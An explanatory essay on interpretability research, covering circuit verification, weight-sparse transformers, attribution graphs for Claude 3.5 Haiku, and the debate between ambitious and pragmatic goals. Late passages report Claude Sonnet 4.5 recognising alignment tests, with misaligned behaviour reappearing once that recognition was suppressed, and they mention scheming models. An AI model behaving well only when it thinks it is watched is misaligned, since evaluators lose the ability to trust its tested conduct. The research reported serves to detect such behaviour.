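They propose two guarantees. The first keeps the replacement values fixed and requires the circuit's output to stay close to the network's for every input within a small distance of the chosen ones. The second keeps the chosen inputs fixed and requires the same closeness for any replacement values that the parts outside the circuit can take over a continuous range of inputs. To check either guarantee, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use existing verification software to search for a counterexample.

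Hadad and colleagues tested this on image models. They report that their circuits passed and that tiny changes broke circuits found by sampling. More computing power alone would not be enough to apply the method to language models, because a slightly changed image is still an image, but there is usually no other text within a small distance of a prompt's embeddings.

They also distinguish four grades of minimality. In their example, a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. The first part outputs x₂, the second and third output x₁, the fourth and fifth output x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs with XOR, which always gives x₂.

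| Grade | Requirement | Circuit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer parts works | Part 1 |

Testing one part at a time can mislead, as parts 1, 2 and 3 show. Removing part 2 or part 3 alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves part 1, which gives the right output by itself. A search that removes one part at a time until no single removal works therefore guarantees only local minimality.

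As in the OR system from the previous section, reversing the output of part 2 changes the full network's answer. The smallest circuit contains only part 1, so it can't predict this change.

### Training models with fewer weights

The sign circuit is easy to trace because it involves few weights. OpenAI has tried to make language models easier to trace by training transformers in which most weights are zero. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the circuits for a set of simple tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits could do the tasks without the rest of the model, and removing them severely damaged performance.

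This differs from the sparse attention of Draye and colleagues, which removes connections between positions in the text. Here each neuron or head has fewer weights to begin with, so a researcher can hope to list every weight that a circuit uses. A smaller circuit also makes it more practical to check how the weights compute each variable. But OpenAI still tests these circuits by ablation, which doesn't bound the effect of what a circuit leaves out or rule out a rival explanation.

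As with Draye and colleagues' models, it is unclear how much a sparse circuit reveals about an ordinary model. OpenAI's researchers have started to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their internal states. They train the pair to predict text well even when some layers come from one model and some from the other. This ties the two models' states together, but even if the states match at the end of a layer, the models may have computed them differently.

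*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In ordinary models, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation based on one kind of text may fail on another. The study compared sparse transformers with ordinary ones, including Pythia-70M, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models.

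## How much of a large model's computation circuit tracing recovers

Researchers listed every input and traced every weight for modular addition, but nobody can do that for a language model. Circuit tracing aims only to follow the steps behind a single next-word prediction in a large model. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in two 2025 papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

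### Building an attribution graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs using learned features. Each feature reads the residual stream x at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k up to ℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The transcoder is trained to match the real MLP outputs, with a penalty for activating many features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

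Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which often disagrees with the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token on 50% of test prompts. (The test was fairly hard, because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two corrections. At each layer and position, they add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as a constant called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

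With these values frozen, features affect each other linearly. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. If a source s has activation a(s), its edge to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

and a feature's input, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital and 1 from an error node. The graph predicts that removing the Texas features would lower the total from 6 to 3. It can't explain the 1, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

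The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. An algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges, and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles, and the published diagrams show these groups.

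### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or first identified the state as Texas. The attribution graph shows a two-step route, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". It also shows direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

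Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model. They settled on the groups and labels before measuring the effects.

| Intervention | Effect on other features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" hardly changes | |
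| Suppress "say a capital" | | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | | Sacramento |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Swapping in these features provides the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce "Sacramento". Swaps to places that aren't U.S. states sometimes needed stronger interventions.

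We don't know how much each route contributes in a normal run, because none of these tests isolates the direct route. Suppressing "Dallas" weakens both routes, and the swap shows only that the direct route wasn't strong enough to override the California features.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the model is also guaranteed, because an intervention fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. Up to that layer, a feature's direct effects on other features have to match the graph. The indirect effects and the model's final answer could have differed from the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the final answer as the most important evidence.

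The interventions also often have to be unnaturally strong to change the answer. Researchers set features to negative multiples of their original values, although a feature's activation is never negative on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need this strength because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism. Strong interventions could also have side effects like those that off-distribution states cause in patching.

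### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter figure is the researchers' impression rather than a measurement, but they had little reason to understate their success.

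The largest transcoders had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. These figures compare the transcoders' outputs with the real MLP outputs, so they don't mean that the graphs explain 78% of what Haiku does.

Two other scores, completeness and replacement, measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its own input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.8 because 80% of the input is explained at each step. The replacement score is 0.64 because only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. For one real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. Both scores use the absolute size of each edge,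 so two inputs that cancel out still count as influence.

Pruning lowers the scores further. For an acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70.

On unusual prompts, the errors can hide the computation of interest. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal but did not show what had activated them.

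The labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, a task for which they could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 problems. They had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same features from examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusal, where no one can list every case.

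Interventions on the same task only partly confirmed the simple explanation. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

Each graph also describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders split such concepts into even narrower features. This splitting makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. Researchers can calculate connections that don't depend on the prompt, but many of the strongest connections have no effect because they link features that are never active together. The results were clearer when the researchers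 considered only features active on addition problems.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that, over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. In another test, they disturbed the original model and its corrected replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The changes diverged much more in later layers, especially in size, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

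### Compared with the three older tools

The logit lens can show only content that resembles an output word, while a feature in an attribution graph can stand for "Texas" or for "the next word should be a capital city". The graph also shows which later features each feature affects. Circuit tracing breaks down the MLPs too, which the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small leaves out. Activation patching misses whatever two prompts share, but an attribution graph includes features for shared properties, such as a prompt being about arithmetic.

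Attention is the largest remaining gap. The graph shows what a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. On the running prompt, it would therefore miss the relay signal's effect. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced Haiku's answer "B" to a feature that marks the text after the correct option, but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The intervention experiments also held attention fixed, so they couldn't have revealed this gap.

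Circuit tracing sometimes still requires comparison prompts. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people switch them off. A graph normally shows only active features, so it would omit the "can't answer" features once they are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

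The replacement model can also introduce errors. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. This reinforcement disappeared in the cross-layer version, where one feature can write to many layers at once. Such shortcuts make the graph easier to read, but they misrepresent how the model works if the features really do reinforce each other.

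### Developments since 2025

Kamath and colleagues have since extended the method to attention scores. Anthropic has released an open-source library for circuit tracing, so other laboratories can check the method on models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions.

The most ambitious claim about scale rests on weaker evidence. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) group the nodes of attribution graphs into clusters and search the clusters for circuits, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They report that circuits of 49 to 347 nodes preserve 91% of behaviour on modular arithmetic. But they leave out attention heads. They also acknowledge that 15% to 20% of the variance remains unexplained,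 and that they validated the circuits partly with the same kind of ablation they had used to find them. They claim a speedup, but only over checking every possible subgraph, which practical methods such as ACDC don't do. The results show that such a search can run on a large model, but not that it finds the model's mechanisms.

### Whether completeness is worth pursuing

These limits bear on a wider dispute about what interpretability researchers should aim for. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues for trying to understand networks fully. He proposes two kinds of test for progress:

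- Researchers explain in words when each feature is active, predict its activations from the explanation, and substitute the predictions for the real values. The model should perform as well as before.
- A circuit should pass causal scrubbing, or a stricter successor, without any loss of performance.

Gao says that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so for now researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually raise the standard. A nearer goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He works on weight-sparse models, which he considers more rigorous than circuit tracing but harder to scale.

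His main argument against settling for partial methods is that researchers may not be able to tell a trustworthy model from a scheming one by behaviour alone. He adds that if they don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working on future models.

A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than a person can take in. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. Weaker arguments might be enough, but the commenter has become less optimistic about them because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

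In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team judges a method by a proxy task, a measurable task chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting or probing, and developing new ones only if those fail.

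Anthropic's researchers didn't need a circuit for one test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal states, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) stresses that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

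The team's best argument against the ambitious programme comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders, which also break internal states into features. They spent much of 2024 on these and found designs that lowered the reconstruction error, but they couldn't say how low it had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The same doubt applies to Haiku's 21.7%, since nobody knows what researchers could conclude from a figure of 10%.

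The DeepMind team don't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with more time, and they don't want it to stop. One commenter on their post objects that the most important discoveries in science came from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used. The team allow exploratory research, but recommend limiting its time and checking the results on a proxy task.

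*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose coauthors include Lindsey of Anthropic and Nanda of Google DeepMind, treats understanding a network's mechanisms as a means to concrete scientific and engineering goals. It argues that the methods still need conceptual and practical improvement. Success then seems to depend on the goal. This gives the pragmatists a reason to keep improving the basic methods, and those seeking a more complete account a reason to say what it would be for.

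The pragmatic standard seems right for tasks with an independent measure of success. The Sonnet experiment had one, because the rate of misaligned behaviour visibly changed. But the experiment only partly corrected the problem, so it couldn't establish how much misaligned behaviour remained hidden. Gao's case is stronger when researchers want to conclude that a model is not doing something, because they then need to know how much their method could have missed.

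Attribution graphs don't yet give a complete account of a model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Because their method can miss features, they warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it is safe.
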